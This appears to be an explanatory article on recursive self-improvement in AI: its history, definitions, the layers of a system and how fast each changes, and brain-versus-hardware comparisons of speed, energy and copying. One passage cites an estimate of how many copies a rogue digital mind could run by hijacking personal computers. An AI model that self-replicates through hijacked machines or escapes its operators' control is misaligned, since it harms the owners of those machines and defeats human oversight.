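# How hardware and architecture shape recursive self-improvement in AI

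## What recursive self-improvement is and which parts of an AI system can change

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes changes that leave it, or its successor, better at making further changes. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a thought experiment about machines nobody could build. In the 2020s engineers began to build systems that carry out parts of it. How far and how fast the process could go may depend on the system's substrate, which is the physical material it runs on (such as neural tissue or silicon chips), and on its architecture, which is how its software is designed to represent information, learn and search.

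The argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make." The argument doesn't require a particular kind of hardware or software, though Good had one in mind. He thought designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and the longest part of his paper, some twenty pages, covers cell assemblies, groups of neurons that he took to hold memory and meaning.

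Good's machine is already far above human level when the process starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was more interested in how a weaker machine might reach that level. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) used the name "seed AI" for an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He divided any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. Human culture grows faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content make the improver itself more intelligent. He knew of no process in nature that works this way, and he thought a system had to be fairly intelligent already before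 it could improve itself much.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed the older literature in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) and distinguished self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself but gets no better at anything. In self-improvement, a program tunes itself against a fixed measure, and the gains soon shrink. In recursive self-improvement, the program must also get better at improving itself. Running a program on itself does not guarantee this. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster might gain 20% the first time it rewrites its own code, 3% the second time and nothing a few passes later. Buying more memory does not count as recursive self-improvement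 either, though inventing a faster kind of memory would.

Yampolskiy also identified the key premise of Good's intelligence explosion, as the philosopher David Chalmers stated it: more intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If that premise fails, the process can slow to a halt even if every generation is better than the last.

### Ordinary learning, and people who build AI with AI

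By the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), self-improvement is recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Most machine learning is not recursive. A spam filter that retrains every night on new mail gets better at catching spam, but the retraining procedure stays as the engineers wrote it. A chatbot that corrects its own draft improves the draft but keeps nothing, which *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classes as local improvement.

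Researchers can run that test as an experiment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) considers an improver that studies a robot's failures and writes procedures for teaching the robot. The experimenter has the improver revise itself twice, once with access to what it learned from earlier repairs and once without, then tests both versions on failures that neither has seen. To pass, the informed version must outperform both the uninformed version and the original improver; better performance by the robot is not enough.

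Researchers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help to improve models, while others use it only when that feedback exceeds a certain strength. Yampolskiy's definition is stricter still and covers only systems that would escape diminishing returns. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "open-ended" only for systems that also change the standard by which they judge their own changes. Almost none of the 1,250 papers they collected studies such a system.

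The definition at the start of this section requires a change to the improver but does not require improvement to accelerate, because only evidence can show whether it does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, reports that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Nobody has yet shown that this improvement reliably accelerates.

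When a laboratory's staff use AI to build better AI, people remain part of the process. Yampolskiy called this indirect recursive improvement and doubted that "self" was the right word for it, since the scientists themselves don't change. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread across social media in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool. That figure doesn't measure how much of the progress in AI came from Claude. Chen and colleagues point out that people still choose which research problems matter, and Yudkowsky had already described a stage in which an AI does much of the work while the programmers' creativity drives nearly all the advance.

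*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR. The report estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously had in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the figure.

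### Neural networks, transformers and two ways of searching

Nearly all of these systems are built around a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The network consists of many small units arranged in rows. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (for example, "if the sum is negative, output zero") and passes its output to the next row. A large language model, the kind of network behind Claude or ChatGPT, has billions of weights or more. The weights hold what the network has learned and are not chosen by a person.

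Gradient descent chooses them. The weights start out random. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight: how much the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

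It then repeats this with the next examples, an enormous number of times. One backward sweep through the network computes all the slopes together, which makes the method practical even with billions of weights. The whole computation is called a training run.

A transformer is a neural network architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and that most large language models use. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In an operation called attention, the network scores how relevant other tokens are to each token and mixes in their information in proportion to those scores. After many rounds of this, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so writing text about its own design does not change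 the network.

Evolutionary search doesn't need slopes. It makes varied copies of some candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. It works on anything that can be scored, including program code and circuit layouts, where adjusting a value slightly may not make sense. It is wasteful because a score measures how good a candidate is but doesn't show which change would improve it. Yudkowsky described biological evolution as design-and-test with no intelligence, and noted that it copes badly when two changes help together but do harm separately. Some recent systems use a language model to propose the variations, so the changes are chosen with some intelligence.

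### Five layers and how long each takes to change

Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy mostly pictured recursive self-improvement as a program rewriting its own source code. Yampolskiy suggested that the abbreviation RSI might stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement". This doesn't describe present-day systems well, because the code that defines a transformer is short and most of what the system can do is stored in its weights.

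*RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, breaks the system down more usefully, as S = (θ, H, P; R). θ is the weights, and H is the scaffold, which many authors call the "harness": the ordinary code around the network, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow. P is what the system has stored from earlier rounds, such as records and experimental code. R is outside resources, including training services and computers. In this environment, an improving agent may rewrite the weights, the scaffold or both, but it only uses the resources. A more ambitious system could also redesign the training method or the hardware, which brings the number of changeable layers to five.

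They differ enormously in turnaround time, the time from proposing a change to having a tested system that contains it.

| Layer | What it contains | Typical turnaround time |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes and data | Records that the system writes and later reads back | Minutes |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory and control flow | Minutes to hours, most of it testing |
| Weights | What the network has learned | Hours to days for a small model or a light adjustment; weeks to months for a full training run |
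| Architecture and training algorithm | The network's design and the rule that sets its weights | Hours to days for a trial on a small model; months at full size |
| Chips | The processors that do the arithmetic | Years, from design through manufacture to installation |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on ordinary engineering practice. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a measured value for small models. It describes an experiment in which an automated search cut the time needed to train a network to the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

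The gaps matter because recursion works by repetition. A system that tests one scaffold edit every hour gets through 8,760 in a year, but it completes only four steps if each needs a three-month training run. The table does not show whether thousands of small edits add up to as much improvement as four new networks.

The layers are also not fully independent. A new architecture usually makes the old weights useless, so it requires a new training run, whereas engineers can generally move existing weights onto new chips. A change to any layer may or may not be recursive. For example, a note recording a customer's address helps with one task, but a note that takes seconds to write could make every later round of improvement better if it records which kinds of experiment have wasted time.

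### What counts as the "self"

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, so the "self" in self-improvement might mean a single running copy or the weights that all the copies share. It might also mean the laboratory, with its staff and AI together, or the whole industry, including chip makers. The economist Robin Hanson explored something close to the laboratory sense in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), using an imaginary firm called UberTool whose tools improve one another.

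Whether an AI counts as improving itself depends on what one treats as the system. If Claude writes much of the code for training the next Claude, no running copy changes, but the laboratory has improved its means of improving. Whether the model has improved itself depends on whether its successor counts as the same self. One contributor to the online discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "hard" recursive self-improvement when an AI modifies itself and "easy" when it builds a successor, and suspects that neural networks may be incapable of the hard kind. Yampolskiy gave the distinction less weight, reasoning that a system that replaces most of its own code in every generation is in effect building a different system that pursues the same goals better.

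Here, "self" means the AI system, a model with its scaffold, together with the successors it helps to build. If people do part of the work, the laboratory is what is improving itself, and should be described that way. A system improved by an outside agent does not count as improving itself. *RSI-Env* includes an example of this, a "Teacher" configuration in which a fixed external agent upgrades the target system over repeated rounds.

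One question is how such a system differs from a human mind, which also learns and studies itself, but which nobody can copy, pause or rewrite. Another is whether the system's architecture affects how fast it improves. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) allowed for two main types of seed AI, one designed unlike the brain and one that is a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Good's argument applies equally to both, but they may have different layers, and those layers may take different amounts of time to change.

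## How digital hardware differs from the brain in speed, energy and copying

A whole-brain emulation and a transformer would differ in almost everything about their design, but both would run on digital chips instead of neurons. Chips' speed advantage over neurons is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, although writers on superintelligence often credit digital hardware with an advantage of many orders of magnitude. The advantage in copying is clearer, because brains can do nothing like it.

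### Neurons and chips compared

A neuron signals by firing, which sends a brief electrical spike down a long fibre called the axon. It can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor goes through about two billion clock cycles in that time. These commonly cited figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

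| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest basic rate | About 200 spikes a second per neuron | About 2 billion ticks a second |
| Signal speed | 120 metres a second or less | Up to 300 million metres a second, over optical links |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | Expandable to a warehouse or beyond |
| Power | At least 10 watts | About 1,000 watts for one AI chip |
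| Working memory | Four or five items | Several books' worth of text, for some language models |

The brain's power figure comes from a Gresham College lecture, and the chip's is a round number for current data-centre hardware.

Signal speed limits how large a thinking machine can be. Bostrom supposes that any two parts of it must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. Under this condition, a biological brain can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, whereas an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. But 10 milliseconds is some 20 million ticks of a two-gigahertz processor clock, and the brain is more compact relative to its operating speed. A fast axon carries a spike 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds between two firings, far enough to cross the whole brain. Light covers only 15 centimetres in one clock tick, so a signal takes more than 600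 ticks to cross a 100-metre computer hall. Very large digital systems therefore spend much of their time waiting for signals to arrive.

### How much computation would match a brain

Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the question may not have a single answer, since a brain doesn't work through a list of sums. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took up a more tractable question. He asked how many FLOP per second (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers) would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods for estimating the number.

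The method Carlsmith trusted most estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. It assumes that a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of a spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP per second and multiplying the high values gives 10^17, the range Carlsmith found plausible. The Gresham College lecture does a similar calculation, with a quadrillion synapses at ten bits a second each, and gets 10^16.

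A second method takes a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up that system's computation to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. The third method sets an upper limit using Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics which states that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 10 watts can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith only sketched the fourth method, which works from the brain's internal communication.

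Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. His estimate does not cover copying a particular brain, which could require far more computing power. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP per second for running an emulation in real time.

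If 10^15 FLOP per second is about right, processing power stopped being the obvious obstacle some time ago. In 2020 a $10,000 chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP per second, and the largest supercomputer about 4 × 10^17. Carlsmith warned against using this to predict when human-level AI will arrive, since someone still has to create the software, and a computer also needs enough memory and a fast enough connection to it. The memory figures are even less settled than those for processing. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone. Yet when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, its synaptic weights alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes, about 80 million times as much. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

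### The brain's low power

The brain is probably much more energy-efficient than digital hardware, but how much more depends on where its computing speed falls in Carlsmith's range of estimates. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second on a kilowatt. If that is enough to match a brain, the brain is about 100 times as efficient. At the top of the range, 10^17 operations a second, a machine would need 100 kilowatts, and the brain would be about 10,000 times as efficient. At the bottom, 10^13, a machine would need only 10 watts, and the brain would have no advantage.

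Power limits the number of artificial minds that can run at once. On the same assumptions, and leaving out cooling, a gigawatt data centre could run from ten thousand to a hundred million brain-equivalents, with a million as the middle case. The world's eight billion human brains together use about 80 gigawatts. To outnumber humanity, a data centre would need efficient software, a lot of electricity or both.

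### Why the clock ratio misleads

A processor that ticks two billion times a second ticks ten million times as often as a neuron that fires 200 times a second. But one tick does much less work than one round of neural firing, so the ratio doesn't show that a digital mind would think ten million times faster. Bostrom points out that a brain has time for at most about a hundred sequential steps in a second, but billions of neurons can fire in parallel, and a processor needs many ticks to imitate even one step.

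In a large language model the delay comes mostly from memory. The weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, and the processor has to fetch them before it can multiply by them. They don't fit inside the processor itself, so it has to fetch them again for every token. Some models use only a portion of their weights for any one token, and the portion in use is the "active" weights. When a model writes one token at a time, this sets a floor:

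time per token ≥ bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

To produce each token, a machine running a model with 50 billion active weights at one byte each must read 50 gigabytes from memory. If its memory delivers 64 terabytes a second (eight fast chips working together, for example), each read takes about 0.8 milliseconds, so the machine can produce at most 1,280 tokens a second. A two-gigahertz processor goes through about 1.6 million clock cycles in the time it takes to produce one token.

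The hardware spends nearly all of those clock cycles waiting for data from memory. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 100 billion operations per token. Eight chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could finish them in about 0.0125 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 98% of the time. Carlsmith noted that FLOP per second is often the wrong bottleneck to focus on, and one of the experts he consulted observed that the brain stores its long-term memory in the same place as it computes. The brain therefore doesn't have to fetch synaptic strengths from a separate memory.

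At its limit of 1,280 tokens a second, the model produces roughly a thousand English words a second. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech, gives an average of about six syllables a second across spoken languages, or two three-syllable words. The model at its limit is therefore about 500 times as fast as a person talking. Publicly available services mostly run well below that limit, at tens to a few hundred tokens a second. Words are also a poor unit of thought. People see many things at a glance that a model works out over thousands of tokens, and a model can take in several books in seconds because it reads many tokens in a single pass through its weights. A speed advantage of somewhere between ten and a thousand times is still very large, but it is far smaller than ten million times.

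The processor can use its idle arithmetic capacity to serve many conversations at once, because it can apply each weight it fetches to all of them. On the figures above, it could serve about 60 conversations in little more time than one takes, though fewer in practice because each has its own stored text to read. At present, digital hardware therefore makes it easier to run more instances of a model than to make each one faster. Engineers can partly get around the minimum time per token, for instance by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass.

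Changes to either hardware or software can lower this floor on the time per token. Redesigning the chips to raise the bandwidth takes years. Software changes can reduce the bytes read, by storing each weight in half a byte or activating fewer weights per token, and engineers can often test them within days. A self-improving AI trying to double its speed would therefore do well to start with software.

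### What faster thinking buys in research

An AI researcher's day includes a lot of waiting for computers to finish. If an artificial researcher thinks 50 times as fast but the experiments run at their old speed, the gain for the whole project is much smaller than 50. The formula for this is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised in 1967 for programs that run on several processors at once. Sotala applied it to digital minds, as a warning that several orders of magnitude in computing power might yield a much more modest change in speed. It carries over directly to research:

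S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the project's original time spent on the part that speeds up, k is the factor by which that part speeds up, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. If the project originally took 1 unit of time, the part that doesn't speed up still takes 1 − p and the part that does now takes p/k, so S is 1 divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose thinking, reading and writing code take up 60% of a ten-month project, and running experiments takes the other 40%. If the first group of tasks runs 50 times faster (p = 0.6, k = 50), it takes under four days instead of six months. The experiments still take four months, so the overall speedup is S = 1/(0.4 + 0.012), or about 2.4.

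| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up at k = 50 | Overall speed-up with infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

In the first row, going from 50 times faster to infinitely fast adds almost nothing to the overall speedup. Even if the ten-million-fold clock ratio were the right number, the overall speedup would be 2.5 times.

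Amdahl's law treats p, the share of the work that can be sped up, as fixed, but a fast researcher would try to raise it. With time to spare, it could design each experiment more carefully, drop the hopeless ones, get more out of old data or replace a large test with a small one. Sotala cites a related reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who noticed that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, a fast researcher could run the same number of experiments but put far more thought into each. The benefit would depend on the field. In pure mathematics p is close to 1, but it is lower in robotics, where physical tests take the same time however fast the researcher thinks.

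Fast hardware can also make it tempting to act without waiting for results. Sandberg (2018), in a paper on the effects of faster computation, warned that fast decisions may not be better, because they may rest on little data. An AI that revises itself every hour but needs a month to learn whether a revision worked will make about 700 changes before it learns whether the first one did.

Sotala also describes a "speed explosion", an old idea in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation in less time. By Amdahl's law, the loop can't run faster than its slowest unaccelerated step, which here is building the computers.

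### Copying, pausing and restoring

Digital memory stores each bit as one of two well-separated physical states. If a voltage drifts a little, the circuit pushes it back to the nearer state, so small errors don't accumulate, and a short check calculation catches nearly all the rest. A model's weights are a long file of such bits, so copying the file reproduces the model exactly, and a copy of the copy is just as good. Two copies can still behave slightly differently, because programs usually pick tokens with some randomness and different chips may round their sums differently.

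A brain has no such file. Its knowledge lies in the strengths of its synapses, which vary continuously, and Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists can't record from all the synapses of even one neuron at the same time. People pass on what they know by talking, which is far slower than copying a file. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a link that carries 400 billion bits a second can transfer it in 20 seconds. According to *Professional or Amateur?*, speech conveys around 35 to 40 bits a second in every language. At that rate, conveying 8 trillion bits would take between 6,300 and 7,200 years of talking without a break.

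Comparing the speed of speech with that of digital copying somewhat understates what speech can convey, because a listener already shares most of the speaker's picture of the world and a few bits can communicate a lot. But people have no way to transfer an entire skill, including the parts they can't put into words, and for that kind of transfer the comparison is fair.

An operator can also pause a running model by saving its weights together with the text and intermediate results it is working on, then switch the machine off and resume a year later at the same point. Sotala relays a suggestion from the researcher Carl Shulman that operators could save a copy of an emulated worker when it is fresh, delete the running one when it tires, and start again from the saved copy. Doing this to an emulated person would raise ethical questions, but it is already routine with language models, since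 each new conversation starts from the same saved weights.

Copying is valuable in self-improvement mostly because it makes mistakes reversible. A system can change a copy of itself, test it and keep the original in case the change fails, whereas a surgeon who alters a brain can't restore its earlier state. Sotala imagines a mind testing thousands or even millions of variants this way, but admits that some changes could cause harm that shows up only after a long time.

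A new copy of a digital mind requires only the hardware to run it. Sotala compares this with a human worker, who takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. He also estimates that a rogue digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many personal computers as the most successful malware of the day. This assumes that each computer is 100 times as powerful as a 2012 machine and that one mind needs 10^13 FLOP per second. With Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, the number of copies would be 120.

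### Pooling what the copies learn

Identical copies can also learn separately and combine the results, which is harder than copying and possibly more important. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed neural networks, attributes chatbots' broad knowledge to this in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). He describes thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes.

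The method extends the gradient descent rule by one step. Every copy starts with the same weights and reads different examples. Each copy computes its own slope for every weight. The copies then average their slopes and all make the same change:

new weight = old weight − (step size × average slope)

If three identical copies of a model process different examples and find slopes of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for the same weight, the average slope is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02 in all three, so the copies stay identical and can repeat the process. The error over all the examples is the average of the copies' separate errors, so its slope is the average of their slopes. The copies therefore end up with the same weights as one machine that processed all the examples and then took one step.

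Each time the copies share what they have learned, they exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights, so for a terabyte-sized model this can mean another transfer like the 20-second one above. Laboratories shorten these transfers by putting the chips close together on fast links, or make them less frequent by letting each copy work alone for many steps before the copies average their accumulated changes. Larger batches also bring diminishing returns, because once a batch is large enough, more examples hardly change the average slope. The copies share changes this way only during training runs. The thousands of copies of a chatbot that are talking to the public at any moment normally keep their weights fixed, and what users tell one copy doesn't reach the others until the company trains on it.

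Averaging the weights of two networks fails when their architectures differ, because a given weight in one has no counterpart in the other. It can fail even when the architectures are the same. For example, a tiny network can output whatever number it receives by using two units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Unit A multiplies the input by 1, so it handles positive numbers, and the network multiplies A's output by 1. Unit B multiplies the input by −1, so it handles negative numbers, and the network multiplies B's output by −1. A second network, trained from a different random start, has learned the same thing with the two units swapped. Averaging the two networks makes every weight (1 − 1)/2, which is zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

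Large networks have billions of weights and a vast number of such rearrangements, so two networks trained separately from the start will generally have very different weights and produce nonsense when averaged. Copies that split off recently from a common ancestor still have similar weights and usually combine well, but the results get worse the longer they train apart. Bostrom similarly wrote that minds can swap memories directly only if they share a standard format, and he did not expect the first brain emulations to have one.

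When networks can't share what they have learned by averaging, one can train to imitate another's outputs, or they can exchange text, records and data. This is slower than averaging but still much faster than teaching in a human classroom. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them, because it may not show what caused what.

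### Mortal computers

Hinton also connects copying with energy. Engineers built digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This requires every chip of a given design to behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power. Because the chips behave identically, the same program runs on any of them, and if one burns out, the program can continue on another. Hinton calls such software immortal.

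A machine that learns what to do could use analog computation instead of digital, with physical quantities such as voltages standing directly for numbers, at very low power. No two analog chips are quite alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that learning can compensate for these manufacturing variations, but the resulting network suits only its own piece of hardware. Its knowledge is therefore lost when the hardware fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and the brain is an example. A successor can learn only by imitating its predecessor's outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful.

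*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that the savings in energy and hardware cost from mortal computation outweigh the loss of copying. Hinton instead concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. Thousands of digital copies can pool what they learn, and digital machines can use backpropagation, which computes how the error changes with each weight and scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

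I find nothing in Hinton's abstract that measures this, and the claim needs splitting up.

Chatbots have taken in more text than any person could read, as Hinton says, but people learn far more from each example. His argument also depends on the current state of analog learning procedures, which could improve. If power ever becomes the tightest limit on AI, cheap mortal hardware would look more attractive than it does now.

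### Three lists of digital advantages

Several writers have tried to list all the advantages a digital mind has over a biological one. The most recent list is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from the level of one human to a level far above large groups of experts. Its six advantages match much of what Sotala and Bostrom had proposed.

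| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Sotala, 2012 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Better communication | More sensors |
| Internal processing speed | Serial and parallel power | Faster elements, faster internal signals, more elements |
| Working memory and memorisation | More memory | Storage capacity |
| Moving between computers | Hardware upgrades | Reliability and lifespan |
| Lossless replication | Copyability | Duplicability |
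| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing |
| (none) | Better algorithms, new mental modules, changed motivation | Editability, new modules and algorithms |
| (none) | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination |
| (none) | Freedom from human biases | (none) |

The bottom three rows are missing from the 2026 list partly because that list was meant to collect advantages that grow as computers get faster. But the advantages in those rows are also the least certain. Sotala acknowledged that many of his advantages assume a mind that is easy to understand and modify, and the neural networks that engineers later built are neither. The advantages in the other rows don't depend on understanding the mind, since anyone can copy a file without knowing what is in it.

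Genewein and colleagues argue that more computing power widens the gap on all six of their points, because people gain much less from faster computers. They concede that analog computation could, in principle, use less energy.

### A thousand copies with the same blind spot

Perfect co-operation between copies has a drawback that the older lists omit. A thousand copies of one model checking a design tend to miss the same flaw, because they have learned the same things from the same data. People make different mistakes, so in a group that size one person will probably catch what another missed.

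Statistics gives the size of the effect. When n judges each make errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), averaging their judgments is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand judges are equivalent to about 10 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and to about 2 if it is 0.5. No single value is known to hold for all models and tasks, but even a low correlation greatly reduces the benefit of adding judges. This matters for self-improvement because the copies that approve a change may share the weakness that produced it.

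Mixing in different models would lower the correlation but rule out averaging their gradients, so a developer has to balance the two. Genewein and colleagues describe both extremes as possible futures and don't predict which will happen. One has huge collectives of nearly uniform agents that constantly share knowledge, and the other has a market of very diverse specialists.

### Does a narrow channel force deeper thought?

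Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the advantage at the top of the DeepMind list may be a handicap. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines an "embodiment factor" as computing power divided by communication bandwidth. A desktop computer performs about 10 billion operations a second and can send about a billion bits a second, so its factor is about 10. Lawrence's figures for a person are 10^18 operations and 100 bits a second, which give a factor of 10^16.

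People can share almost nothing of what goes on in their heads, so Lawrence compares the mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels. Since people can't consult a common model of the world, each has to build their own, including models of other people, and use it to work out what is worth saying. In one of his examples, a woman whose mother is gravely ill hears her partner put the kettle on and bursts into tears because she understands that he knows. The message contains hardly any bits, and she understands it because of the models they have of each other. Lawrence suggests that a machine that can transmit everything is not under the same pressure to build such models.

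These estimates are uncertain. Lawrence (2026) uses 2,000 bits a minute for people and 600 billion for machines. His course notes, *Narratives in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, express the ratio as the time needed to communicate one second of computation, which is minutes for a computer and 5 billion years for a person. The 2017 ratio would have given about 300 million years, and Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 would reduce that by another factor of a thousand. The gap is enormous on any of these figures, so the argument doesn't depend on which one is right.

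The evidence that a narrow channel produces abstraction is indirect. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes under a constraint on how much information the earlier part of a message must carry about the later part. Codes that kept this quantity low broke messages into separate, meaningful pieces much like words and phrases. The quantity is also lower in real languages than in artificial baselines, across sounds, word forms, grammar and word meanings. So a bottleneck can give rise to structure in a code, but the experiment didn't test whether it also gives rise to deep models in the mind that uses the code.

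Language models also don't fit Lawrence's comparison well, because a desktop computer's network connection is a poor guide to how they communicate. A model that picks from 100,000 possible tokens sends at most 17 bits with each one. The 50-gigabyte model above spends 100 billion operations on each token, which gives it a factor of about 6 billion, much closer to Lawrence's figure for a human than to his figure for a desktop. The model also learned from text written by people, whose own communication is limited to a narrow channel. Genewein and colleagues think training on human data seems to produce systems that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. The doubt is most serious for later systems that learn mainly from one another by exchanging weights and gradients instead of words, because nothing would force them to express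 what they know compactly.

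## What brains and neural networks can read and change in themselves

Anyone can copy, pause or restore a neural network without knowing what its weights mean. Improving it on purpose is harder and draws on four separate abilities. A system has access if it can get a full description of its own design, including what it has learned. It understands that description if it can predict what a given change will do. The other two abilities are testing a change on a copy before adopting it and undoing the change later.

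| | Human brain | Hand-written code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to its own design | Almost none | Complete | Complete, once someone supplies the file |
| Understanding of it | Slight | Good, but weaker in very large programs | Slight |
| Testing a changed copy | Impossible | Easy | Easy, at the cost of computing time |
| Undoing a change | Rarely possible | Easy | Easy |

These scores are rough, but a trained network clearly has more in common with hand-written code than with a brain, except in understanding.

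### The human baseline

People change their own brains whenever they learn, because learning changes synapses. But they can choose only what to practise, not which synapses change, and they can't inspect the result or correct a single connection. Reading one's own genome doesn't help much, because it contains instructions for growing a brain but is too small to record what a particular brain has learned. The genome holds about 0.8 gigabytes, while storing just one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 12,500 gigabytes.

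Some direct changes to the brain are reversible. Caffeine wears off within hours, and a doctor can switch off an implanted electrode that does more harm than good. Neither the drug nor the electrode can add a skill or correct a false belief.

People also can't properly test a change to themselves. A student who tries a new way of studying never finds out how they would have done without it. They can compare this year's marks with last year's or a classmate's, but much else will differ too. A network can be run on the same test both with and without the change.

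### How people advanced with nearly the same brain

People have become far more capable despite these limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind help explain how by dividing improvement into genetic, cultural and cooperative kinds.

Genetic improvement slowly changes the brain's inherited design. At 25 years per generation, only about 200 generations have passed since people invented writing 5,000 years ago. Cultural improvement adds to what people pass on, such as mathematics, tools and experimental methods. Cooperative improvement comes from how people organise themselves. A hospital can treat illnesses that no single doctor could, even if none of its doctors has become cleverer.

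Most of the progress since the invention of writing must have been cultural and cooperative, since a physicist today has much the same brain as a Bronze Age scribe. Neither cultural nor cooperative progress requires anyone to know how a brain works, yet they were enough to get people to the Moon. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement.

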